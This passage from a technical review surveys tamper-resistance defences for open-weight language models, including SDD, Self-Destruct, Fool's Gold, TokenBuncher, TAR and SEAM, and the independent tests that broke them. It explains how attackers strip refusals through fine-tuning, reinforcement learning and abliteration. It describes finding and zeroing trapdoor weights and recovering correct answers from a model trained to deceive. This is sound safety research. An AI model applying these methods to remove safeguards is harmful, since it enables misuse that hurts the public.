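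SDD doesn't appear to harm ordinary use or benign fine-tuning. It even raised the pretrained model's MMLU score by 7 points, perhaps because the training data served as a first round of instruction tuning. However, the benign fine-tuning test used general conversations and measured general knowledge, so it doesn't show whether a company could teach the model a specialized task, especially one close to a forbidden topic.

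### What an ordinary user sees

Users who get a refusal know that the model understood the request and won't help, so they can rephrase it, explain their purpose or look elsewhere. An irrelevant answer, such as a biography of a novelist, looks like a malfunction, and users may try again several times before they give up.

This matters most when someone has a legitimate reason to ask. The 14 categories include self-harm, drug abuse and political controversy. A person who asks about self-harm may need to hear where to get help, and an unrelated answer could harm them. Chen and colleagues do not report how often SDD models give irrelevant answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

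They do offer a variant that puts a fixed statement before each unrelated answer. The statement begins, "I refuse to answer your question for responsible and ethical reasons", and warns that an irrational answer follows. This version refused explicitly more often than either the original SDD model or the undefended one, and resisted attacks about as well as SDD. Users would still see irrelevant text after the refusal, and the researchers acknowledge that a person would not decline this way.

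### Self-Destruct: an error without training

A developer can also make a model fail without training it. In *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026) edit the weights of a single attention head, a part of the model that relates words to each other. They compare the model's internal activations on 260 harmful and 500 harmless prompts to find directions that are strong for the harmful prompts and almost absent for the harmless ones. They then add very large weights along those directions.

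An attention head multiplies two vectors, the query and the key. On a harmful prompt, the edit makes each about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ long, so their product exceeds $3.39 \times 10^{38}$, the largest number that the common BF16 format can hold. The calculation overflows, and the user gets an error message or, in some settings, a row of exclamation marks. On nine of the ten models tested, the edit was better than the other defences at blocking prompts designed to trick the model.

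Fine-tuning an edited model fails from the first step, because the gradients are no longer valid numbers. But it fails on harmless data too, so honest customers can't train the model either. Anyone with the weights can also undo the edit, as Katz and colleagues concede. Normal weights in these models have at most two digits before the decimal point, so a search for values above 100,000 finds the altered head, and setting those values to zero disables the edit. A training objective can instead spread its changes over many ordinary-looking weights, and it can at least be designed to distinguish harmful training from harmless training.

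### Fool's Gold: wrong answers for the attacker

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that an attacker will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the answers it then gives untrustworthy. The attack, abliteration, finds a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal and removes it from the weights without fine-tuning. The defended model is meant to refuse as usual before the attack, and afterwards to give fluent, confident answers with a critical mistake, such as a wrong quantity or temperature.

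The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first loss term is the cross-entropy on false answers, computed under a simulated abliteration. The other terms are computed on the unattacked model and preserve its refusals and its answers to harmless requests. A second stage attacks the model again, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer the flawed ones.

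Russinovich showed why the simulated attack matters in a small experiment that trained a model to produce a harmless marker phrase. With the simulation, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% after it. Without the simulation, the figures were 78% and 0.14%. SDD is meant to resist fine-tuning rather than abliteration, but like the version without the simulation, it trains a behavior only in the unattacked model and relies on that behavior having the right effect after an attack.

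Seven of the eight models tested met the study's criteria. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of their answers to new chemical and biological requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. Another language model rated the answers, and corrections based on an expert's judgments roughly halved the estimated gains.

An attacker can sometimes recover the correct answer by asking the same question 64 times and combining the most common details. This gave a fully usable procedure for 8% of the tested requests on one model but 63% on another. Fine-tuning on another model's hazardous answers also helped attackers, reducing the share of fatally flawed answers on one model from 83% to 30%. The defence offers no protection if the original weights are already public.

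A deceptive model, unlike a collapsed one, gives no sign that anything is wrong. People who download a modified copy without knowing its history could act on its false answers. A mistake that makes a procedure fail can also make it more dangerous. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any defended model and writes that a release would need a warning for downstream users.

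## TokenBuncher: collapse under harmful reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning attacks described so far train a model to copy answers the attacker supplies. In a reinforcement learning attack, the attacker supplies only questions and a way to score answers, and the model produces the answers itself. In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this attack is more dangerous and present a defence against it. They posted their work in August 2025 and presented a revised version at a computer-security conference in November 2026.

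### Learning from scored answers

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The model samples several answers to a question.
2. A reward function scores each answer. It can be another model or a simple check, such as whether a sum is correct.
3. The software compares the scores.
4. Training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each of $K$ answers an advantage, which sets how strongly training changes its probability:

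$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $K$ rewards.

Suppose an attacker's reward function gives 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to a refusal. If the model refuses three times and complies once, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The harmful answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58, so the model becomes more willing to comply. If it refuses all four times, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Ordinary safety training can stall in the same way, which *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) calls "advantage collapse".

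Supervised training does not have this problem, because the attacker's data contain the harmful answer even if the model would never produce it. The earlier model can begin its reply only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and it chooses "Sure" with probability $p$. Supervised training on "Sure" raises the logit of "Sure" by $1-p$ times the learning rate. With a reward of 1 for "Sure" and 0 for "Sorry", the expected reward is $p$, and its gradient with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$.

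| Probability of "Sure" | Supervised push | Reinforcement-learning push |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

GRPO reduces the effect by dividing by $\sigma_R$, which gives a rare success a large advantage, but the model still has to sample that success first. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. For any question, the gradient of the expected reward is at most a constant times $\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible answers. The gradient therefore vanishes when all likely answers receive about the same reward, even if that reward is very low.

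This is why TokenBuncher makes a model nearly certain of its answers to harmful questions, while TAR and SOPHON's uniform loss spread predictions out. Spread-out predictions would give reinforcement learning more varied answers to select from. But near-certainty does little against supervised training, which pushes the model towards "Sure" most strongly when it is most certain of "Sorry".

### How harmful reinforcement learning compares

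Feng and colleagues attacked three open models with both kinds of training, using similar amounts of compute. They tried three learning rates for supervised training. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests, and their columns show the share of answers that a classifier labeled harmful. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge. WMDP-evil consists of WMDP questions that Feng and colleagues rewrote to state a malicious purpose.

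| Attack | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 5.8 | 89.4 | 57.2 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, lowest rate | 22.8 | 30.0 | 87.6 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
| Supervised, middle rate | 38.3 | 65.5 | 33.2 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Supervised, highest rate | 44.0 | 68.1 | 49.4 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 57.1 | 65.3 |

Reinforcement learning made the model the most harmful, with almost no loss of general ability. It also produced the highest harmfulness scores on the other two models. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) write in *Bait* that several concurrent studies reached the same conclusion.

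The figures may overstate how much ability supervised training destroys. At the middle rate, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 56 points, but on MATH, a harder test, it fell only from 70.4% to 61.0%. A loss of mathematical ability should have hurt the harder test at least as much, so the model may partly have picked up an answering style that suits GSM8K badly. On WMDP-evil, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing before the attack, presumably because it refused most questions, so the rise in its score doesn't mean that it learned dangerous facts.

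### Entropy as the reward

The defence starts from a limit on the attacker's gradient. Feng and colleagues prove that, early in an attack,

$$\|\nabla J\| \le C\sqrt{\bar H}$$

where $J$ is the attacker's objective, $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's answers, and $C$ depends on the network and the size of the rewards. If the entropy reaches zero, the attacker's gradient does too.

The limit is loose, because cutting the entropy to a hundredth of its value only lowers the limit to a tenth. The proof also treats a whole answer as a single choice, while TokenBuncher reduces the average entropy per token. An answer of 100 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each still has a total entropy of 1. The theorem therefore explains the idea but doesn't show how much entropy a defender must remove.

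Feng and colleagues first tried to minimize the entropy directly on a set of harmful questions. This helped only a little. After a GRPO attack, the protected Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.5% on HarmBench, compared with 45.0% for the undefended model. The protected model still gave a few harmful answers to some of the attacker's questions, which the defender had not used, and the attack amplified those answers.

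They then used reinforcement learning for the defence as well. TokenBuncher samples four answers to each question $q$ and rewards each answer $y$ with

$$R(q,y) = \begin{cases} -\bar H\big(p_\theta(y \mid q)\big) & \text{if } q \text{ is harmful} \\ -D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q)\big) & \text{if } q \text{ is ordinary} \end{cases}$$

If four answers to a harmful question have average entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. On ordinary questions, the reward keeps the model close to the original, $p_{\text{ref}}$. Feng and colleagues expect this approach to generalize better to new questions because sampling also produces rare answers, which training can suppress.

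This reward would score a confident harmful answer as highly as a confident refusal. The method therefore relies on the model already refusing most harmful requests and on stock refusals being very predictable.

Feng and colleagues call TokenBuncher the first effective defence against harmful reinforcement learning. Cao (2025) had already proposed a defence based on a similar principle in *Fight Fire with Fire*. That defence trains the model to give short, uniform refusals, so the attacker has nothing to reward.

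### The Token Noiser

Low entropy makes the harmful answers unlikely but does not remove them. Suppose the model begins its reply with "Sorry" 99% of the time, "Sure" 0.9% of the time, and something else 0.1% of the time. If an attack lowers "Sorry" to 50% and keeps the ratio between the other two the same, "Sure" rises to 45%.

The Token Noiser scrambles those proportions. At each position in the answer to a harmful question, it keeps a share $1-\lambda$ of the probability for the dominant token $y_t^\star$ and spreads the rest over all other tokens with random weights $\tilde z_y$ that add up to 1:

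$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TN}} = \sum_t \Big[ -(1-\lambda)\ln p_\theta(y_t^\star) - \lambda \sum_{y \ne y_t^\star} \tilde z_y \ln p_\theta(y) \Big]$$

Feng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, "Sure" would then have a probability of about 0.00001%. If an attack lowered "Sorry" to 50%, "Sure" would rise only to 0.0005%. Almost all the remaining probability would go to random tokens, so the attacker would get gibberish.

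The random weights change at every step, so over many steps the other tokens get equal shares of probability on average. The Token Noiser is therefore close to label smoothing applied only to harmful questions. TokenBuncher does use near-uniform predictions, but only for the tokens other than the dominant one.

A model that met this target exactly would pick a random token 1% of the time, so about a quarter of its 30-token refusals would contain at least one. The published refusals have no stray words, but Feng and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens when sampling for their harmfulness tests. A user who samples from the full distribution might see stray words.

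The noise also raises the entropy that the reward is meant to lower, so TokenBuncher alternates the two losses instead of adding them. It trains for 200 steps, using only the entropy reward for the first 25. The training data are 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails and 800 ordinary ones.

### Results under attack

Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. The undefended models ended with harmfulness scores of 43% to 57% on HarmBench and 68% to 86% on StrongREJECT. No model defended with TokenBuncher exceeded 2% on either benchmark.

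The next table compares defences on Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The GSM8K column shows accuracy before any attack, and the other two show results after a GRPO attack.

| Defence | GSM8K before | StrongREJECT after | WMDP-evil after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| RepNoise | 77.0 | 75.4 | 62.3 |
| CTRAP | 60.2 | 68.7 | 53.4 |
| Booster | 69.0 | 57.2 | 38.5 |
| SEAM | 36.4 | 71.9 | 53.3 |
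| TokenBuncher | 87.6 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

SEAM and CTRAP barely slowed the attack. One likely reason is that both build their traps around the gradient from fixed harmful answers, whereas the gradient in this attack comes from answers the model writes itself. Poor tuning may also have weakened them. Feng and colleagues used each method's default settings, whereas Wang and colleagues had chosen SEAM's learning rate separately for each new model. SEAM's GSM8K score dropped sharply before any attack, which suggests that the defaults suited this model badly.

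TokenBuncher also worked on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 0.3% on StrongREJECT after a GRPO attack, compared with 78.9% without the defence. It did less for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was not fully safe even before the attack. The attack barely raised the model's score, from 12.1% to 12.5%.

### Which part causes the collapse

Feng and colleagues attacked versions of Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Token Noiser to separate the effects of the defence's two parts. They also tried to undo the first part with an attack that rewards high entropy as well as harmful answers. Scores are percentages measured after the attack.

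| Attack and defence | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without Noiser | 2.2 | 89.0 | 57.2 | 46.7 |
| Standard, full defence | 0.3 | 68.8 | 45.1 | 8.0 |
| Entropy-raising, without Noiser | 71.9 | 87.8 | 56.7 | 39.2 |
| Entropy-raising, full defence | 1.6 | 58.4 | 44.8 | 6.6 |

Low entropy alone is a form of blocked learning. It stops the standard attack on StrongREJECT and preserves the model's general ability, but an attacker who knows about it can reverse it. It also doesn't work well on WMDP-evil, where the attacked model still answered many questions correctly.

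The Token Noiser causes the loss of ability. Before the attack, the fully protected model scored 87.6% on GSM8K and 56.1% on MMLU-Pro. The undefended model kept its scores under the same attack, so the defence must be responsible for the drop. The collapse is only partial, because the attacked model still solves 69% of school mathematics problems, unlike a SEAM model that has fallen to chance.

On harmful questions the damage is plainer. In the published samples, the attacked model gave garbled refusals, broken Dutch, or strings of random characters.

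### Ordinary use and benign fine-tuning

TokenBuncher had little effect on normal use. Across the three main models, scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most 2.6 percentage points, and some rose. Creative writing scores hardly changed, which matters because creative work needs varied output. The models complied with 88% to 96% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, two to three percentage points less than before.

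Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected Qwen2.5-3B on harmless data, none of it close to a forbidden subject. The model learned number puzzles by supervised training and school mathematics by reinforcement learning about as well as the undefended model. The defence survived both, as well as a round of training on human preferences, and later harmful reinforcement learning produced harmfulness scores below 1% in all three cases.

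### Unfamiliar questions and supervised attacks

Harmfulness scores stayed at or below 3.1% when Feng and colleagues varied how the attacker sampled answers or extended the attack to 500 steps. The scores rose to about 14% when the harmful questions were very different from the defender's, for example when they were framed as role-play or invented scenarios. Adding a tenth of those questions to the defensive training brought the scores down to 0.5% or less. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on how varied its training questions are.

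A bigger weakness is that supervised training can make harmful answers likely again, which then gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Razin and colleagues found that a short supervised phase restores learning in ordinary tasks. On some datasets, after supervised training on 1% of the inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

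When Feng and colleagues added supervised training before the harmful reinforcement learning, TokenBuncher no longer kept the model harmless. With more supervised training, harmfulness rose and mathematical ability fell. They count this as a success because the attacker ends up with a worse model. But they compare this model with an undefended one attacked by reinforcement learning alone, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the defence and how much from the supervised training. In their earlier test, supervised training alone cut the undefended Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 89.4% to 33.2%.

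Adding SEAM's self-destructive and refusal terms to a TokenBuncher model made its abilities fall much sooner, after very little supervised training. Feng and colleagues concede that an attacker can still get harmful-sounding answers from a weakened model, and warn against treating the defence as a "silver bullet". All these results come from TokenBuncher's developers. TokenBuncher is not among the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed or the seven that Hossain and colleagues re-implemented.

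A fine-tuning service can also defend itself during training, since it controls how the model samples answers and learns from them. Huang and colleagues' method, Bait, mixes known harmful answers with the model's own before the customer's reward function scores them. If the function gives the harmful ones higher scores, the service reverses the rewards. In their main test, this kept harmfulness at 6.8%, compared with 28.6% without the defence, and the model still learned the customer's harmless task.

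## What later and independent tests found

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the defences. Zloczower and colleagues, who propose no defence of their own, asked what happens when an attacker keeps training. This matters especially for general collapse, which in principle should do more damage the longer an attack lasts. They posted their study in May 2026 as *One Step to the Side* and later renamed it *A Few Steps Further*. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cites it under the earlier title.

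### Four loss templates

Their division of fifteen defences into anchoring (blocked learning) and self-destruction (general collapse) describes how the defender wants an attack to fail. A second classification describes how the defender represents the future attacker during training. It has four templates, each of which adds something different to an ordinary loss for safe and useful behavior:

| Template | What the defender trains for | Examples |
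|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behavior that survives small changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Internal representations of harmful text that carry little usable information | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A chosen outcome after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | A link that makes progress on harmful data damage other abilities | SEAM, SDD |

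A look-ahead defence minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$$

where $\theta'$ are the weights after the simulated attack and $R$ is a penalty. TAR and CTRAP share this form and differ in $R$, which penalizes success at the forbidden task in TAR and continued usefulness in CTRAP.

The templates simplify some of the methods. For example, SDD counts as a coupling trap even though the link is meant to come only from its data, not from a term in its loss.

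All four templates deal with a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for only a few steps. After release, the attacker's loss contains none of the defender's terms, so nothing in the loss preserves the protection. Zloczower and colleagues predict that enough training will move any of these models out of the region where its protection works. They don't prove this, and their argument gives no estimate of how much training is enough.

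*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a partial answer for look-ahead defences that use the first-order approximation. Suppose the defender simulates $T_s$ steps, the real attack takes $T_a$ steps, and both use plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. The relative error in the defender's training gradient is then at most

$$\eta\,\big[M_h T_a + M_s G\,(T_a - T_s)\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

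$M_h$ and $M_s$ are upper limits on how fast the gradients of the harmful loss and the safe-answer loss change. $G$ is an upper limit on the ratio of the harmful gradient's length to the safe gradient's length during the steps that the defender did not simulate. If the error is below 1, a small enough defensive step is sure to help against the full attack.

For illustration, suppose $M_h$ and $M_s$ are 10, $G$ is 1 and the learning rate is $10^{-5}$. For an attack of 3,375 steps, the limit is about 0.67 if the defender simulated one step and 0.34 if the defender simulated all of them. A longer simulation therefore lowers the limit, but it doesn't remove the first term, which comes from the second derivatives that the approximation ignores and grows with every step the attacker adds.

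### Keeping the attack going

Zloczower and colleagues tested their prediction on six defences: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning, which trains a model to forget harmful answers while its weights are slightly perturbed. The six did not include SEAM, MLAC, TAR, SOPHON or TokenBuncher.

They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then used LoRA to train the defended and undefended models on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

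The researchers measured the model at 21 checkpoints in each run. For harmfulness, they used a judge model from the StrongREJECT benchmark to rate 1,000 answers from 0 to 1 by how useful each would be for the harmful request. For capability, they averaged accuracy on four general benchmarks, using 600 questions in total.

The researchers kept the attack simple so that, if resistance faded, the extra training would be the likely cause. They included no ordinary data to protect the model's abilities and no changes aimed at a particular defence. They borrowed the idea of lengthening the attack from research on adversarial inputs, where testers double an attack's length to check whether it succeeds more often.

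All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they were at release, by an average of 0.372. That count can exaggerate the problem because it includes increases as small as 0.022. The Llama-3.1-8B results are more informative. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The defences often did not slow the attack much. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same period of training as in the undefended model. Sometimes the attack increased both harmfulness and capability. At the highest learning rate, the Vaccine version of Llama-2-7B rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness and from 0.451 to 0.537 in capability.

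One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr-7B, where it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended model's capability was only 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. A developer would be unlikely to release a model that had lost so much capability.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with one random seed and one dataset, and they built the defended models themselves. They also used the same capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, including SDD. These limitations could change individual results, but they are unlikely to explain why six different defences ended so close to the undefended model on Llama-3.1-8B.

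### CTRAP and SDD in the long attacks

Only CTRAP and SDD, of the defences in the study, are designed to cause general collapse, so their capability scores matter as much as their harmfulness scores.

In the run described earlier, the capability score of the CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B fell from 0.574 to 0.501 as its harmfulness rose to 0.521. The final capability score was still far above the roughly 0.25 that guessing would give. The defence itself had lowered the score by 0.090 before the attack, more than the 0.073 lost during the attack, which is a poor result for a developer who wants only attackers to lose capability.

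Zloczower and colleagues plot SDD's results as curves and give no separate figures for it. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, however, all six defences, including SDD and CTRAP, had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527. The judge rates how useful an answer is, and a model that produced gibberish could hardly score almost as high as the undefended one, so neither SDD nor CTRAP reduced the model to gibberish in this setting. The scores do not rule out a loss of knowledge, because fluent answers can get high ratings and still be wrong.

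Capability fell more clearly with VAA, a defence that was not built to cause collapse. Qwen3-8B with VAA became less capable as it became more harmful at every learning rate, and the run described in the background section ended at chance level.

### Searching for the best attack

An attacker can change more than the length of an attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues, who had found that TAR's resistance depended on the order of the attacker's data, warned about this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Henderson, who led the work on MLAC, was a co-author. Zloczower and colleagues reported that several changes mattered for RepNoise and TAR, including changes to the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule and prompt format.

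Hossain and colleagues note that developers' papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas other teams have found that the best defences withstand several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure for unlearning methods meant to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues point out that there is also no agreed list of attacks that a defence should have to survive.

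Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such tests more systematic. They released it in February 2026 and presented it that August at KDD, a data-mining conference. It covers nine kinds of tampering. Eight fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data, and the ninth manipulates the model's internal representations.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the software tries 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. It discards every result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, then keeps the most harmful of the rest. This rule suits defences that aim at general collapse, because it discards attacks that ruin the model.

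The first experiment covered 21 models, five of them with defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 without breaking the rule on capability. None of the five defences aims at general collapse, but one was TAR, in the version its developers released. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it also greatly reduced capability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of its answers were correct but in the wrong format, and allowing for this raised the score only to 24%.

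In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defences to three models. SDD was the only one of the seven that was collapse-inducing in the stricter sense. TamperBench does not cover SEAM, CTRAP, SOPHON or TokenBuncher.

SDD made almost no difference. The testers found little effect at its original learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so they trained with a rate 40 times higher. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the SDD-trained model's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

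They also repeated some of SDD's original tests and got similar but not identical results. The defence withstood fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and the model lost general knowledge after training on 50 or 100. SDD therefore seems to have a real effect on small attacks with fixed settings. The wider search found settings that made other models harmful without much loss of ability, as one would expect if the collapse depends on how the attacker trains.

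### TAR and SEAM in other hands

The evidence on TAR is mixed. When Hossain and colleagues trained three models with TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* found that TAR did worse than plain safety training with no special defence. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on three harmful datasets and tested each result on three sets of harmful requests. TAR led to more harmful answers in all nine cases. When BeaverTails was used for both the attack and the test, the rate of harmful answers was 79.6% with TAR and 38.8% with plain safety training.

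These researchers were promoting a rival defence, PATCHER, which simulates many-step attacks and reuses each one for several defensive updates to save computation. Their result for TAR is still plausible, because in its developers' own tests the version of TAR that protects refusals was less safe than the ordinary model even before an attack. PATCHER lowered the BeaverTails figure to 18.1%. But its advantage shrank on another dataset, where 71.4% of answers to AdvBench requests were harmful, compared with 76.1% after plain safety training.

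Kuo and colleagues got a better result for TAR and a bad one for SEAM. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest film reviews, for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. A classifier then judged the answers to new harmful questions:

| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% |
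| SEAM | 73.4% |
| Booster | 71.8% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% |
| TAR | 50.4% |

SEAM's developers had reported a harmfulness score of only 9.5% for Llama-2-7B after training on data that were 20% harmful. The gap could be due to Kuo and colleagues' use of a newer model and different harmful data for the defensive training, or to the fact that SEAM's developers had attacked for only 250 steps. Still, an attacker can choose the number of steps, and a defence that works only with carefully matched training data is of limited use.

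Kuo and colleagues do not report the model's general abilities after this attack, so it may have collapsed. That seems unlikely, because SEAM models did not collapse in the developers' own tests with mixed data. If it did not, the attack succeeded and left the model's general abilities intact.

Before any attack, SEAM also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 68.0% to 63.0% and raised its refusals of harmless instructions from 0.1% to 2.6%. TAR lowered MMLU accuracy to 47.4%, which makes its better result in the table less attractive.

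As noted earlier, attackers can also bypass SEAM without any gradient-based training.

### How defenders can reply

A defence that can be broken could still be worth having if breaking it takes enough time or money to put some people off. SOPHON, for example, kept an image classifier useless for about ten epochs before the attack began to succeed.

For language models with open weights, the extra compute an attacker needs seems small. Casper and colleagues made the same point about attacks lasting thousands of steps. TamperBench's search is automatic, and none of its fine-tuning runs lasts more than 1,024 steps, so someone with enough compute for one attack probably has enough for 40. A long delay would be more useful, but in most of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose about as early with a defence as without one.

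A better reply is that some attacks succeed only by damaging the model. This fairly describes the attacks on Qwen3-8B defended with VAA and, to a lesser degree, those on Zephyr-7B defended with CTRAP.

But fine-tuning can also damage a model that has no defence. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful result without limiting the loss of ability, full fine-tuning cut an undefended Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. When they limited that loss, they found gentler settings that still made the model harmful. An attacker whose model collapses can run the same kind of search. It is uncertain whether this would defeat SEAM or CTRAP, because none of the tests described here included such a search.

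The case for these methods is strongest in fine-tuning services, where the provider controls the training and a defence that works only against short attacks may be enough. Zloczower and colleagues tested only defences that a developer can apply before releasing the weights.

Hossain and colleagues found some support for this when they tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, on defences whose settings they had tuned against it. Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A simplified version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, the same defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or more. Both methods are designed to block learning, so the test does not show how well a collapse trap would work under the same limits.

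The attack by Kuo and colleagues is also a concern for fine-tuning services, because a real customer might use a similarly low learning rate and mostly harmless data. SEAM barely reduced the harm from this attack. CTRAP's developers had used a very similar mixture of film reviews and harmful examples, and their models averaged at most 3.6% harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues did not include CTRAP, so their work doesn't show whether it would do as well in an independent test.

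Recent reviews are cautious about making open-weight models resistant to tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes tamper-resistant fine-tuning as promising but so far hard to achieve robustly. The framework adds that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Such an attack needs no harmful data, so a model trained to collapse only in response to harmful gradients might never do so.
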